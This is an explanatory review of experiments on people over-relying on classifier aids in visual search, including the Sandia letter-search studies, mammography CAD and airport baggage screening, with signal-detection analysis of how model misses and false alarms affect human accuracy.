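# Over-reliance on AI in visual search, and whether warnings about model errors help

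## The task: searching images with a classifier's help

Visual search is the task of finding a target among other things. People do it when they look for a pen on a cluttered desk, and some do it for a living. Radiologists look for tumours in breast X-rays, and airport screeners look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Often a classifier, a program that sorts images or parts of images into categories, also processes the picture and marks whatever it classifies as the target. The person sees the marked picture and makes the decision.

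No such program is always right, and one reason to keep a person involved is that they may notice its errors. But in experiments, people who have the program's help sometimes do worse on the images it gets wrong than people who have no help at all. Researchers call this pattern over-reliance. An obvious remedy is to warn people, either to stay vigilant for errors that may be rare or to expect a particular kind of error. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) examined both over-reliance and warnings in five experiments from Sandia National Laboratories, a research laboratory of the US Department of Energy.

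### Mammograms and baggage

In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and arbitration settles any disagreement. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) doubt that this system can last, because there are more women to screen and fewer trained radiologists. One proposed substitute for the second reader is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious regions in an image. The marks may appear with the mammogram or only after the reader has searched it once.

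A mark shows the reader where to look but not what is there. According to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008), readers never find some of the cancers they miss, and notice but dismiss others. A mark can help with the first problem, but the second depends on the reader's judgement. Early CAD left readers a lot to judge. In a 2003 test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software made an average of 2.8 marks per case. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. The same review says the US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing any marks, and forbade them to drop a finding of their own because the software had not marked it. The regulator had evidently considered that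 an aid can mislead both by marking the wrong thing and by leaving something unmarked.

The contents of a bag have no fixed layout as anatomy does, so baggage screeners have few expectations about where a threat might be, and the colours in the image are artificial codes for density and material, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) explains. At many checkpoints, an explosives detection system draws a frame around areas that may contain explosive material. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of using this frame. Under "on-screen alarm resolution", the screener inspects the image, judges whether the alarm is correct, and sends the bag to a second inspection if it could contain a prohibited article. Under "automated decision", every bag with an alarm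 goes directly to the second inspection. The better current systems raise an alarm on 75% to 90% of explosives and on 6% to 20% of harmless bags. They do not detect guns or knives, so the screener has to search for those whether or not there is an alarm.

Newer detectors do look for other prohibited items. A July 2026 list from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) names systems from two developers that meet the conference's first performance standard for detecting these items. One of the two, Smiths Detection (2026), advertises its product for "alarm-only" screening, in which operators view only the bags that the software has flagged. Operators would then be unable to catch a target in a bag the software had failed to flag. The experiments on over-reliance concern the older arrangement, in which a person sees every image.

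These jobs differ from most laboratory tasks in their target prevalence, the share of images that contain a target. In cancer screening and baggage checks it is well below 1%, while laboratories usually set it at 50%, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Many airports deliberately raise prevalence by projecting pre-recorded pictures of threats onto the images of real bags. This also gives screeners feedback on their performance that they would otherwise lack, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

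### Five kinds of trial

The aid is the classifier, real or simulated, whose output the person sees. If an image holds at most one target and the aid makes at most one mark on it, the image falls into one of five categories.

| Trial | The image contains | The aid marks | Correct human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | a target | the target | present |
| Correct rejection | no target | nothing | absent |
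| Model miss | a target | nothing | present |
| Model false alarm | no target | something else | absent |
| Combined error | a target | something else | present |

The person searching sees only an image, with or without a mark, and isn't told which type of trial it is. If there is no mark, the trial is either a correct rejection or a model miss, and she has to search the whole image to find out which. If there is a mark, she can start by checking what it surrounds, and she is done if it is a target. Otherwise, she still has to search the rest of the image, because the trial could be a model false alarm, with no target present, or a combined error, with a target elsewhere.

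In experiments that ask only whether a target is present or absent, a participant who sees the mark in a combined error and answers "present" without checking is correct by accident. In one of the Sandia conditions, the aid was right on 80% of 120 images, and its 24 errors were split evenly into model misses, model false alarms and combined errors, with eight of each. A participant who never searched, and answered "present" whenever there was a mark and "absent" whenever there was none, would be right on the 96 images the aid got right and on the eight combined errors. That is 104 out of 120, or about 87%, so a participant can get a good overall score without checking any of the images.

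A better measure of checking is the error detection rate, the share of trials with a wrong model output that the person still answers correctly. The imaginary participant still gets eight of these 24 trials right without checking, all of them combined errors. Matzen and colleagues therefore left combined errors out when they compared the effects of different instructions. Model misses and model false alarms don't have this problem, because anyone who copies the aid gets those trials wrong.

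"Miss" and "false alarm" are also the standard names for a person's own errors, which are easy to confuse with the model's. A person misses a target when she answers "absent" for an image that contains one, and makes a false alarm when she answers "present" for an image that doesn't. If she copies the aid, she repeats the model's misses and false alarms, but she can also miss a target without copying it. In a combined error, for example, she may see that the mark is wrong, search the rest of the image carefully, fail to find the target and answer "absent". People can also miss a target that the aid has marked correctly, though they seldom do.

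Other researchers group the same five kinds of trial differently. Kunar and Watson, who put red boxes on mammograms, use the labels "Correct CAD", "Incorrect CAD" and "No CAD". Incorrect CAD covers the combined error if the image contains a cancer and the model false alarm if it does not. No CAD covers both the model miss and the correct rejection. Huegli and colleagues use "miscue" for a specific kind of combined error, in which the frame warns of explosives in one place and a gun or a knife is in another.

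### The Sandia procedure

All five Sandia experiments used the same pictures. Each showed ten grey letters on a cloudy grey background, five in lighter shades and five in darker ones. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly centred. The distractors had the crossbar off centre, so they looked rather like an L. Any letter could point up, down, left or right. Some letters stood out less than others, depending on the cloud behind them. To keep this from favouring one kind of trial, the researchers built the pictures in matched sets, with targets and distractors of the same shade in the same places across conditions.

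Each participant saw 120 images in random order. Of these, 72 (60%) contained a target according to the description of the method, but the account of the third experiment gives the share as two thirds. The aid either drew a blue square around one letter or drew no square. The instructions described it as a machine learning algorithm that "may not be accurate 100% of the time" but should help people search faster. Participants saw example pictures of a hit, a correct rejection and a combined error, and read that their job was to report whether a perfect T was present, whatever the aid showed. The image stayed on the screen until they clicked "Target Present" or "Target Absent". They got no feedback on whether they were right. At the end they estimated how often the aid had been correct.

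In the first experiment, people did the task without the aid, which provided the unaided baseline. The second varied how often the aid was right, from 50% to 95% of the images, and the third varied the mix of error types. The fourth and fifth changed only the last screen of instructions. In the fourth, people were told that one kind of image was the most important, and in the fifth, they were asked to look out for the aid's errors.

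The participants were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and each received two dollars. In the first experiment, 21 people clicked more or less at random, so the researchers set two exclusion rules for all five experiments. They dropped anyone who failed three or more of ten extra trials that stated which button to press, and anyone who was right on fewer than 60% of the images, since a person could reach 60% by clicking "Target Present" every time. After these exclusions, 1,435 people remained: 37 in the first experiment, 208 in the second, 587 in the third, 303 in the fourth and 300 in the fifth. The second experiment used workers with the site's "master" qualification, which goes to people with a long record of good work. There were too few of them to fill the later experiments, so comparing the second experiment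 with the last three partly means comparing different kinds of worker.

The imaginary participant who copies the aid would have passed the accuracy rule. He would have scored 67% even in the second experiment's worst condition, where the aid was right half the time. The rules removed people who ignored both the images and the boxes, but could leave in people who looked only at the boxes.

### Simulated aids

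The researchers placed the blue squares by hand or by rule, without a classifier. Kunar and Watson did the same with their red boxes, as did Huegli and colleagues with their alarms on X-ray images of bags.

The main reason is that a real classifier does not err at random. The images it gets wrong are likely to differ from those it gets right, perhaps because they have fainter targets or busier backgrounds. If people then do badly on those images, it is unclear whether the wrong output misled them or the images were already hard. Matzen and colleagues assigned errors to matched images, so they could attribute any difference in people's performance to the output. They could also set the exact number of each kind of error, which they could not do with a real classifier.

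It also helps that the experimenter knows the correct answer for every image, which is hard to establish in clinical trials. Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that radiologists are by definition unaware of the cancers they miss, which are discovered only if a later scan or a symptom reveals them. Trials also take years; one comparison of CAD with double reading needed more than seven years of data collection.

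A drawback of simulating errors is that they may not occur on the images where a real classifier would fail. People will catch even fewer errors in practice than in the laboratory if real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also find hard, and may catch more if classifiers fail on images that people find easy. This will vary by classifier and kind of image, and an experiment that spreads errors evenly over matched images cannot determine which is the case. The Sandia aid was also simpler than many real ones. It gave no indication of confidence and made at most one mark, whereas the CAD system of 2003 averaged nearly three per case.

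Matzen and colleagues consider it a major limitation that their Mechanical Turk participants had little reason to do well, and they expect motivated users of a high-stakes system to behave differently. The study by Huegli and colleagues helps offset this limitation because it tested 112 professional screeners on realistic X-ray images, though its aid was also simulated.

### Sensitivity and criterion

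A person who answers "present" to everything finds every target, and no one would call her good at the task. To separate skill from readiness to say "present", psychologists use signal detection theory, which starts from two proportions. H, the hit rate, is the share of images with a target on which the person answers "present". F, the false alarm rate, is the share of images without a target on which she also answers "present". Both describe the person's answers and not the aid's marks. From them come two measures:

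d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 because half the curve lies below its middle, and z(0.84) is about 1.

The formulas assume that every image gives the person some amount of evidence that a target is present, and that noise makes this amount vary even between images of the same kind. The amounts form a bell curve for images without a target, and a second curve of the same width, further up the scale, for images with one. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the person is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires before answering "present", measured from the point midway between the curves. The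 person leans towards "absent" if c is positive and towards "present" if it is negative.

Take an invented case in which a person finds 80% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the images without one. Then z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) about −1.28, so that

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) ≈ 2.12

c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22

She tells the two kinds of image apart fairly well and is a little reluctant to say "present". If she becomes more reluctant, with c at 0.80 and d′ unchanged, her hit rate drops to about 60% and her false alarm rate to about 3%. She then misses twice as many targets as before, even though she is no worse at seeing them.

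An aid or a warning can change either quantity. If a warning merely makes people say "present" more often, they will catch more model misses but also raise more false alarms on images where the aid was right to mark nothing. If it makes them search better, d′ rises. The error detection rate alone does not show which has happened, because each kind of model error has only one correct answer. Model misses, for example, can produce hits but not false alarms. Computing d′ for images without a mark therefore requires taking H from the model's misses and F from its correct rejections.

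z has no finite value at 0 or 1. *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation* (2021) describes a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials each is divided by. If someone finds all 72 targets in a Sandia list, H becomes 72.5/73, or about 0.993. Some of the Sandia conditions have only four trials of a kind, so a perfect score becomes 4.5/5, or 0.90.

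## Over-reliance: when the model's mistakes make people worse

People over-rely on an aid when they follow it, or search less because of it, so much that they do worse on its errors than they would have done alone. Suppose someone using an aid finds 60% of the targets it misses. If she would have found 80% of them alone, the aid has made her miss a quarter of the targets she would otherwise have found, but if she would have found only 60% alone, it has done no harm.

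Measuring over-reliance requires a baseline from people who do the same task on comparable images without the aid. For the model's misses, the baseline is the share of targets these people find. For its false alarms, the baseline is the share of target-free images they correctly call "absent". Over-reliance is how far people with the aid fall below the baseline on images the model gets wrong.

Kunar and Watson use "over-reliance effect" for an increase in missed cancers and false alarms when CAD is inaccurate, which implies a comparison. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) use the word more loosely. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, they write that over-reliance occurs when users fail to balance trust with scepticism and accept inaccurate advice. This definition doesn't specify what the users would have done alone, so it could include a wrong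 answer that the aid did nothing to cause.

A careful searcher in the Sandia task might inspect all ten letters in an image with no blue square, mistake a faint T for an L, and answer "absent". Her answer is wrong and agrees with the aid, so in the data it looks like the answer of someone who saw no square and clicked at once, even though she didn't rely on the aid. The comparison with a baseline still works, because she would have missed the same T without the aid, so her error adds nothing to the gap. But the definition works only for averages, because no one can tell from a single wrong answer whether it came from over-reliance.

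### Automation bias, complacency, vigilance and trust

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can produce errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, such as answering "present" because the aid has boxed an L. It can also produce errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came, such as answering "absent" because the model missed the target and drew no box.

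The bias may cause over-reliance, but a person can have it without over-relying. If she always copies an aid that errs only on images she would have got wrong anyway, she is biased but no worse off. It is also unclear how much the automation matters. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice worsened physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

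Complacency means checking the aid too little because one assumes it is right. It does harm only when the aid makes an error that checking would have caught. Vigilance is sustained readiness to notice rare events, in this case the aid's errors. It can lapse through tiredness or boredom, even in people who do not trust the aid. Unaided searchers also get tired, so the baseline already includes some lapses. Only the extra lapses that occur with the aid count towards over-reliance.

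Trust can be justified even when it leads to errors. If an aid finds nearly all the targets and a full search takes time, it may be sensible to search less when the aid marks nothing. A person who does this will miss some targets she would have found alone, which counts as over-reliance here, but she may still find more targets in total.

### The Sandia baseline

In Sandia's first experiment, the 37 people who remained in the analysis searched without an aid. They were right on 80.2% of the images and found about 74% of the targets. If 60% of the images contained a target, they were right on about 90% of the images without one. The task was hard enough that people missed about a quarter of the targets even though they were trying. Real screening may be similarly hard, since *The message matters*, a study of CAD, cites an estimate that readers miss 20% to 40% of cancers at the initial screening.

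The second experiment added the blue squares. People found a smaller share of the targets the aid missed than the 74% or so expected if the aid had no effect on how they searched unmarked images.

| Accuracy of the aid | Model misses per person | Share that people caught | Difference from 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 66% | −8 points |
| 80% | 8 | 67% | −7 points |
| 90% | 4 | 52% | −22 points |

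About 35 people saw each version of the aid, and their results varied widely. The standard deviations that Matzen and colleagues report imply standard errors of roughly four to six points for the shares in the table. The gap at 90% is much larger than that, but the two smaller gaps could be partly chance. A later section discusses why a more accurate aid should lead to a larger loss. When the model raised a false alarm, the same people were right 94%, 97% and 89% of the time, about as often as the unaided group on images without a target, or more often. The evidence of over-reliance in this experiment therefore comes from the targets the aid failed to mark.

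Only the second group consisted of "master" workers, so the aid was not the only difference between the groups. The masters would probably have found more than 74% of the targets without the aid, in which case the table understates how much worse they did with it.

The third, fourth and fifth experiments again used workers without the qualification, so they match the first one better. Their participants caught between 19% and 51% of the model's misses, depending on the condition. But this comparison is less fair than it looks, because the rule that excluded people for low accuracy helped to remove over a third of the people in the first experiment and only about 12% in the third. People who don't bother to search usually fail the rule if they have no squares to copy.

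If all the extra people who stayed in the third experiment were copyists, they would make up about 27% of the sample and catch none of the model's misses. If everyone else caught 74%, the average would be about 54%. That is much lower than the baseline, but every condition in the last three experiments was even lower. Selection could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

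People with an aid could be using a stricter criterion for reporting a target rather than searching less well. Unaided people found 74% of the targets and made false alarms on about 10% of the images without one, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.3. With the aid at 90% accuracy, people found 52% of the unmarked targets, and they almost always answered correctly when the aid correctly marked nothing. If they made false alarms on 2% of those images, their d′ for unmarked images was about 2.1 and their c about 1.0.

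By this estimate, they could tell the images apart as well as the unaided group could, but needed far more evidence before they answered "present" to an image without a square. Group averages give only a rough d′, and the masters may have been better searchers to begin with. The estimate also doesn't show how people searched. They may have searched the whole image and discounted what they saw because the aid had marked nothing, or they may have given up early, which would also reduce both hits and false alarms. Either way, they treated the missing square as evidence that there was no target. As a result, they missed more targets when the model had missed them too, but made fewer false alarms when the model had correctly marked nothing.

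### When the gain outweighs the loss

Matzen and colleagues found that every version of the aid, even one that was right on only half of the images, went with higher overall accuracy than the unaided 80%. This is compatible with over-reliance, because the aid also helps people find the targets it marks. Assume that they find 99% of those. The aid then gains them 25 points on marked targets and, at 90% accuracy, loses them 22 points on unmarked ones. If it marks a share m of all targets, people with the aid find

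0.99m + 0.52(1 − m)

of the targets, and people without it find 0.74. The two are equal when 0.25m = 0.22(1 − m), which makes m about 0.47. An aid that marks more than 47% of the targets therefore raises the total number found.

The Sandia aid was well past that point. At 90% accuracy it correctly marked 64 of the 72 targets, so a typical person would gain about 16 targets and lose about two.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

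- The 99% is a stretch. Matzen and colleagues report that people were right on 98.8% of the images the aid got right, but only for the version with 50% accuracy, and the figure mixes marked targets with correct rejections.
- The two groups would have done equally well unaided, which the difference in recruitment makes doubtful.
- A target that the aid leaves unmarked while marking something else is as easy to overlook as one in an image with no mark.
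- The loss stays at 22 points whatever share of targets the aid marks. People would probably trust an aid less if it marked only half of them. With a loss of eight points, as at 70% accuracy, the break-even share drops to about 24%.
- Marked and unmarked targets are equally hard to find.

The last assumption holds for the Sandia pictures, because the researchers matched them, but it may well fail for a real classifier. Suppose a classifier marks mostly easy targets, and people would have found 90% of those by themselves. The gain on marked targets is then nine points instead of 25. If the loss on the others remains 22 points, the aid has to mark about 71% of all targets before people find more with it than without it. The calculation also ignores false alarms and treats all targets as equally important, whereas a hospital might care a great deal about which cancers its readers miss, as well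 as how many.

There is evidence that real aids can improve results overall. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard double reading. Readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. We cannot tell from these totals whether readers became worse at finding the cancers that the software missed.

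### Other searches with and without an aid

An early eye-tracking paper, *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), found no such surplus in two laboratory studies with 47 people who were not radiologists. According to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, a trade press report, people using CAD spent much more time on the areas it marked and searched the rest of the image less completely than people without it. Drew told the reporter that the benefit for marked targets "was roughly balanced by the cost of unmarked targets". The researchers designed their artificial CAD to be comparable to a good commercial system, so by his account a good system's benefits and harms could be nearly equal.

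Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, used eye tracking again to study the harm CAD can do when targets are rare. The question had practical importance because several large studies of screening mammography had found that CAD did not improve cancer detection. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) also studied rare targets, in searches of mammograms. People were more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the area that CAD had marked, which is the combined error. The same work also found a benefit when people searched for a range of targets with CAD, since misses did not increase at low prevalence as they usually do.

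An aid can also lower overall accuracy. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, half of the time with an aid. The aid coloured the frame around the image red for a threat and green for no threat, without marking a location. It was right on 85% of the images. Participants uncovered each greyed-out image by moving a small window over it, so the researchers could measure how much of it they had looked at.

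The novices were right on 88.3% of the images without the aid and 86.3% with it. The averages imply that the whole loss came from bags without a weapon, where accuracy dropped from about 87% to about 83%. The aid raised false alarms on eight of these bags in every block of 60 images. With the aid, the novices also uncovered less of the bags without a weapon before answering. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but their criterion shifted towards "present". The aid missed only one target per block, which is too few to establish how people respond to model misses.

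An aid with 85% accuracy did harm here, while one with 50% accuracy helped at Sandia. People working alone were more accurate than the aid in both studies, so that cannot explain the difference. But the Sandia task left more room for improvement, since unaided people were right on about 80% of the images there and about 88% here. The form of the output probably matters too. A person can quickly check whether a box surrounds a T, and if it does, she is done. To check a red frame around a whole bag, she has to search the bag, just as she would without the aid.

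### Are experts protected?

Most of these participants were amateurs with little at stake, but professionals can also do worse when the AI makes mistakes. The most direct test of professionals is a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the examinations in which the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

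The readers in this search task were professionals who served as their own baseline, so differences in recruitment cannot explain the result. Their unaided rate was close to the one at Sandia, and their loss of 32 points was larger than the loss there at 90% accuracy. The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors in the test set than a clinic would see. It is hard to guess which way this biases the result. Frequent errors might make readers more cautious, but readers may also take less care in a test than with patients. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, notes that few studies have measured how CAD changes the way radiologists search, so there is little research to compare with this study.

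Sánchez describes a better-known experiment from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The categories came from BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a breast image is. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the readers confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the most experienced.

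Experience evidently helped, but even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment does not measure over-reliance in search, however, because the radiologists had to grade an image, and finding a target was at most part of that task. In addition, the higher percentages come from mammograms with correct suggestions, so the 37-point fall among the most experienced readers combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Separating the two would require readings made without any suggestion.

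Airport screeners do search, and the evidence of harm among them is milder. Huegli and colleagues analysed the results of 99 screeners who looked for bombs, guns and knives with a simulated explosives detector. One group saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags. A second saw only miscues, which were wrong alarms on bags that had a gun or a knife elsewhere in them. A third saw both kinds. Both groups that received miscues missed more knives than the group that received none, by about eight percentage points. For guns, which are easier to find, the group with only miscues did not differ significantly from the group without any.

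Every group had the detector, so there was no unaided baseline. For knives, the group without miscues is close to one, because none of its knife bags had an alarm. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife bags had a misleading alarm. If the whole loss fell on those bags, the loss on them was about 16 points. That would be substantial for trained people, though smaller than the loss Taib and colleagues found.

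The screeners did fairly well when the detector missed a bomb. They found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, though the detector had marked only 75%. Even if they found every marked bomb, they also found 60% to 72% of the unmarked ones.

Huegli and colleagues argue that complacency cannot explain the missed knives. Only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, and the screeners rated their trust in it at about three on a scale of one to seven, regardless of which errors they had seen. They also dismissed many of the wrong alarms. The researchers suggest instead that a miscue draws attention to itself and may lead people to stop searching once they have dealt with it. If so, a screener who distrusts the aid, checks its mark and correctly rejects it can still do worse than with no mark.

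In experiments published in January 2026, Kokje and colleagues tested non-experts on face matching rather than visual search. Participants saw two faces side by side and judged whether they belonged to the same person. In the first experiment, 94 people recruited from universities judged 192 pairs, a quarter of them without help and the rest with predictions from a real face-recognition program that was right on about 93% of the pairs. Participants did better overall with the predictions, unless they had been told the program was only 70% accurate. When a prediction was wrong, their accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower than when it was right, and lower than their unaided average.

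This drop is consistent with over-reliance, but the difficulty of the pairs may explain part of it. The program's mistakes were real and occurred on only 14 of the pairs, while the unaided average covers all of them. If those 14 were also harder for people, accuracy on them would have been lower even without a prediction, a problem that simulated aids avoid. The two later experiments, with 78 and 75 online participants, also found lower accuracy when the prediction was wrong, but neither had an unaided condition.

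Long use of an aid may also make people worse at searching without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without computer-aided detection, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced the aid, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study did not assign anyone at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. But if using an aid does weaken people's unaided search, comparing experts with and without it will understate the harm, because their unaided performance has already declined.

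## Why people overlook the model's misses more than its false alarms

A person can catch the model's false alarm in the Sandia pictures by looking at just one letter, but she has to search the image to catch a miss. If she inspects the ten letters in random order and never returns to one, she will look at five or six on average to find the target.

She also doesn't know which images contain the errors, so she has to do the same checking on images where the aid was right. Suppose 80 of 120 images contain a target and the aid makes 12 errors, all of them misses. It leaves 52 images unmarked, and she has to inspect all ten letters in the 40 that have no target. Catching the 12 misses takes about 466 looks, or 39 per error. If the 12 errors are all false alarms, 92 images have a square, and she can catch every error with 92 looks, or about eight per error. *Cue relevance drives early quitting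 in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) points out that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked, so real searches take more looks than this.

Besides the difference in effort, someone who searches and finds nothing will answer "absent", which is right when the model has raised a false alarm but wrong when it has missed a target. Without an aid, the Sandia participants were right on about 90% of the images without a target, but found only about 74% of the targets. People would therefore do better on false alarms than on misses even if the aid didn't influence them.

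### Sandia's third experiment

Matzen and colleagues gave different groups of people different mixes of false alarms and misses. They recruited 669 people and analysed data from 587, in 18 conditions of 29 to 36 people each. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, depending on the condition. At each accuracy level, three lists of images each contained a single type of error (false alarms, misses or combined errors), and three mixed false alarms with misses in different proportions. Two thirds of the images in every list contained a target, so target prevalence cannot explain any difference between the lists.

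In the lists with a single type of error, people caught far more false alarms than misses.

| Accuracy of the aid | Errors per person | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36 | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 24 | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 12 | 64% | 37% |

The difference between error types was statistically significant, but the decline between the 70% and 90% accuracy levels was not. People had trouble with misses even when misses were the aid's only errors. In those lists every blue square was correct, so people could have put all their effort into the unmarked images.

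Most people who saw only false alarms caught nearly all of them, but a minority accepted nearly all of them, a split the averages don't show. At 70% accuracy, five people were wrong on all or almost all of the false alarms. At 90%, 11 people were, about a third of the group. Catching a false alarm therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a person looks at the marked letter at all.

Results were less all-or-nothing for misses than for false alarms. At 90% accuracy, the standard deviation between people in the share of errors they caught was 32 percentage points for misses and 42 for false alarms. With averages like these, the maximum possible is 48 points, which would occur if each person caught either all of the errors or none.

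These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the aid causes. If the share of false alarms caught equals the share of people who check the aid's output, and those people find unmarked targets as often as the unaided group did (74% of the time), they would catch 58%, 55% and 47% of the misses at the three accuracy levels. The actual shares were 10 to 12 points lower. By this estimate, nearly two thirds of the gap between false alarms and misses comes from the ordinary difficulty of finding a T, and the rest comes from people searching unmarked images less well than they would without an aid. The groups were small and contained different people, so any one of the three shortfalls could be chance, but there was a shortfall at every accuracy level.

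### Not looking, and looking without finding

Response times help explain why people failed. In the lists with only false alarms, wrong answers were faster than correct ones at every accuracy level, and the difference grew as the aid became more accurate. The people who accepted false alarms evidently hadn't taken time to check them. In the lists with only misses, correct and wrong answers took about equally long. Matzen and colleagues conclude that people were looking for the missed targets but did not always find them.

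That is probably only part of the explanation. When people searched without an aid in the first experiment, they took longer on targets they missed than on targets they found, because they could stop once they found the target. If everyone who overlooked a model miss had searched the whole image, their wrong answers should also have been slower than the correct ones. They weren't, so people probably searched the whole image without finding the target in some cases, and stopped early or didn't search at all in others.

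Eye tracking can separate the two more directly. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to look for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars. Before each picture, participants read whether a simulated AI system had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. Participants had five seconds to answer. The AI was right on 70% of the pictures. The second of two experiments had 30 participants and used only faults that were hard to see. With the boxes, participants were wrong on 51% of the AI's misses and 7% of its false alarms.

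When the model missed a fault, participants looked at the fault in 68% of the pictures but reported it in only 49%. So in about a third of the pictures they never looked directly at the fault. In roughly a fifth, they looked at it, or very near it, and still answered that the chocolate was okay, which can happen even when a person searches carefully.

When people saw only the message, without boxes, they were still wrong on 43% of the model's misses, not significantly fewer than with boxes. They also overlooked 33% of the faults when the message correctly read "faulty" but no box marked them. Most of their errors on the misses therefore happened because the faults were hard to see, as in the Sandia estimate.

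The condition without boxes also shows that ease of checking cannot fully explain why people do well on false alarms. People had to search the entire mould to check a "faulty" message, just as they did for an "okay" message. They were still right on more than 90% of the false alarms, presumably because they searched, found nothing and answered "okay", which was correct.

### Do easy errors keep people checking?

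People learn that the aid is fallible when they catch a false alarm, but not when they overlook a miss. Errors that are easy to see might therefore keep people checking and help them find the hard ones too. Matzen and colleagues base this argument on the lists that mixed the two types of error. The table shows the share of each type that people caught.

| False alarms as a share of errors | Aid 70% accurate | Aid 80% accurate | Aid 90% accurate |
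|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 69% of false alarms, 46% of misses | 71% and 39% | 50% and 26% |
| Half | 66% and 41% | 58% and 30% | 62% and 36% |
| Two thirds | 58% and 44% | 73% and 33% | 89% and 44% |

The results at 90% accuracy fit the idea. When the share of false alarms rose from one third to two thirds, the percentage of them that people caught rose significantly, from 50% to 89%. The percentage of misses they caught also rose, from 26% to 44%, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.08).

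The other results don't fit this explanation. At 70% accuracy, people caught a smaller share of false alarms when these were more common, and about the same share of misses. At 80%, there was no steady trend for either. At 90%, the list whose errors were all false alarms had 12 of them, compared with eight in the list where they made up two thirds of the errors. People therefore had more chances to notice that the aid was fallible, yet they caught only 64% of the false alarms.

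Chance may explain much of this unevenness. Some people accept almost every false alarm, so five more of them in a group of 33 would lower the group's average by about 15 points. The improvement from 50% to 89% is too large for chance to explain, but it appeared at only one of three accuracy levels.

Matzen and colleagues also say that people spent longer on model misses when false alarms were more common. But for the response times of correct answers, they report significant effects only for the aid's accuracy and the type of error, not for the mix of errors. A better test would be whether people search more carefully just after catching an error. The researchers acknowledge that this was difficult to analyse because each participant saw the images in a different random order. The idea that easy errors keep people checking is plausible but has limited support so far.

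### Correct answers to combined errors

In a combined error, as in a miss, the aid leaves a target unmarked, but people did much better on combined errors than on misses. Scores on combined errors did not differ significantly from scores on false alarms. If people who saw combined errors did as well on the remaining images as people in the other lists did, the overall accuracy figures imply that they were right on roughly 63% of combined errors when the aid was 70% accurate and 78% when it was 80% accurate.

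Some of these correct answers may have been accidental, since copying the aid also gives the right answer to a combined error. In the lists where all the errors were combined errors, all the images with a square, and no others, contained a target, so anyone who copied the aid would have scored 100%. The participants scored between 87% and 94%, and some probably lost points because they searched for the real target and didn't find it.

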